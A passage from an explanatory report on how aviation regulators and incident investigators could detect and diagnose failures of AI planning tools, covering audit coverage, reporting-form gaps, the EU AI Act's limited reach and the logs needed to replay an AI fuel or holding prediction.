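Regulators cannot examine every change. NATS notified the CAA of 306 changes between 2020 and 2023, and the CAA audited 93 (30%). It audited none of the upgrades to the flight-planning software that failed, partly because it judged the possible effect on safety to be small. The CAA was right about safety but did not account for disruption. AI suppliers may release updates much more often, so regulators will have to rely more on checking whether an airline's own update process works.

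### Can investigators identify an AI contribution?

Current incident reporting could easily miss a failure of an AI system or its data. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires people in aviation to report events that affect safety, but they can only report what they notice. A crew that lands with little fuel will report the low fuel, but may not know that an AI model influenced how much was loaded. The mandatory data fields in the 2014 regulation include the date, place, aircraft and type of event, but there is no field for an AI system.

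Recent proposals address other gaps. EASA's July 2026 bulletin asks crews to report interference promptly, and IATA wants a standard worldwide report of where the interference occurred, how long it lasted and what effects it had. Such reports would help investigators find a false position, but not the planning tools that had used it. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in products covered by aviation safety law, and the reporting requirement is not among them.

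A simple improvement would be to ask on the report form whether software had recommended or predicted anything relevant. Many people would not know the answer, so the software should automatically link its records to each flight.

Those records have to be specific. When the NATS software stopped, its log showed the time and a lot of data but did not identify the flight plan responsible. Even the engineer who knew the system best had never seen the log message and needed the manufacturer to interpret it. An AI tool should record its version, any random seed, the exact input it was processing, before any automatic correction, and whether each safety check was running.

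With that information, investigators can replay the decision. Suppose a model predicted 10 minutes of holding, the dispatcher loaded fuel for 15, and the flight held for 35. The investigators first confirm that the same version and data produce 10 minutes again. They then change one thing at a time:

| Test | Result that would point to a cause |
|---|---|
| Same version with corrected data | A prediction near 35 minutes points to wrong input |
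| Previous version with the original data | A prediction near 35 minutes points to the update |
| Same version on recent similar flights | Errors well above those at approval point to drift |
| Service log for the hours before departure | A gap in the output points to a stoppage |

None of these tests shows whether the dispatcher would have loaded more fuel without the model. To assess that, investigators need to know what the screen displayed and, if possible, the figure the dispatcher had in mind before seeing it. They also need the records to be kept long enough for an investigation, which IATA says routinely takes more than a year. IATA also says that states completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. If an airline deletes old versions of the model after six months, investigators could have complete data but lack the version they need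 to run it on.
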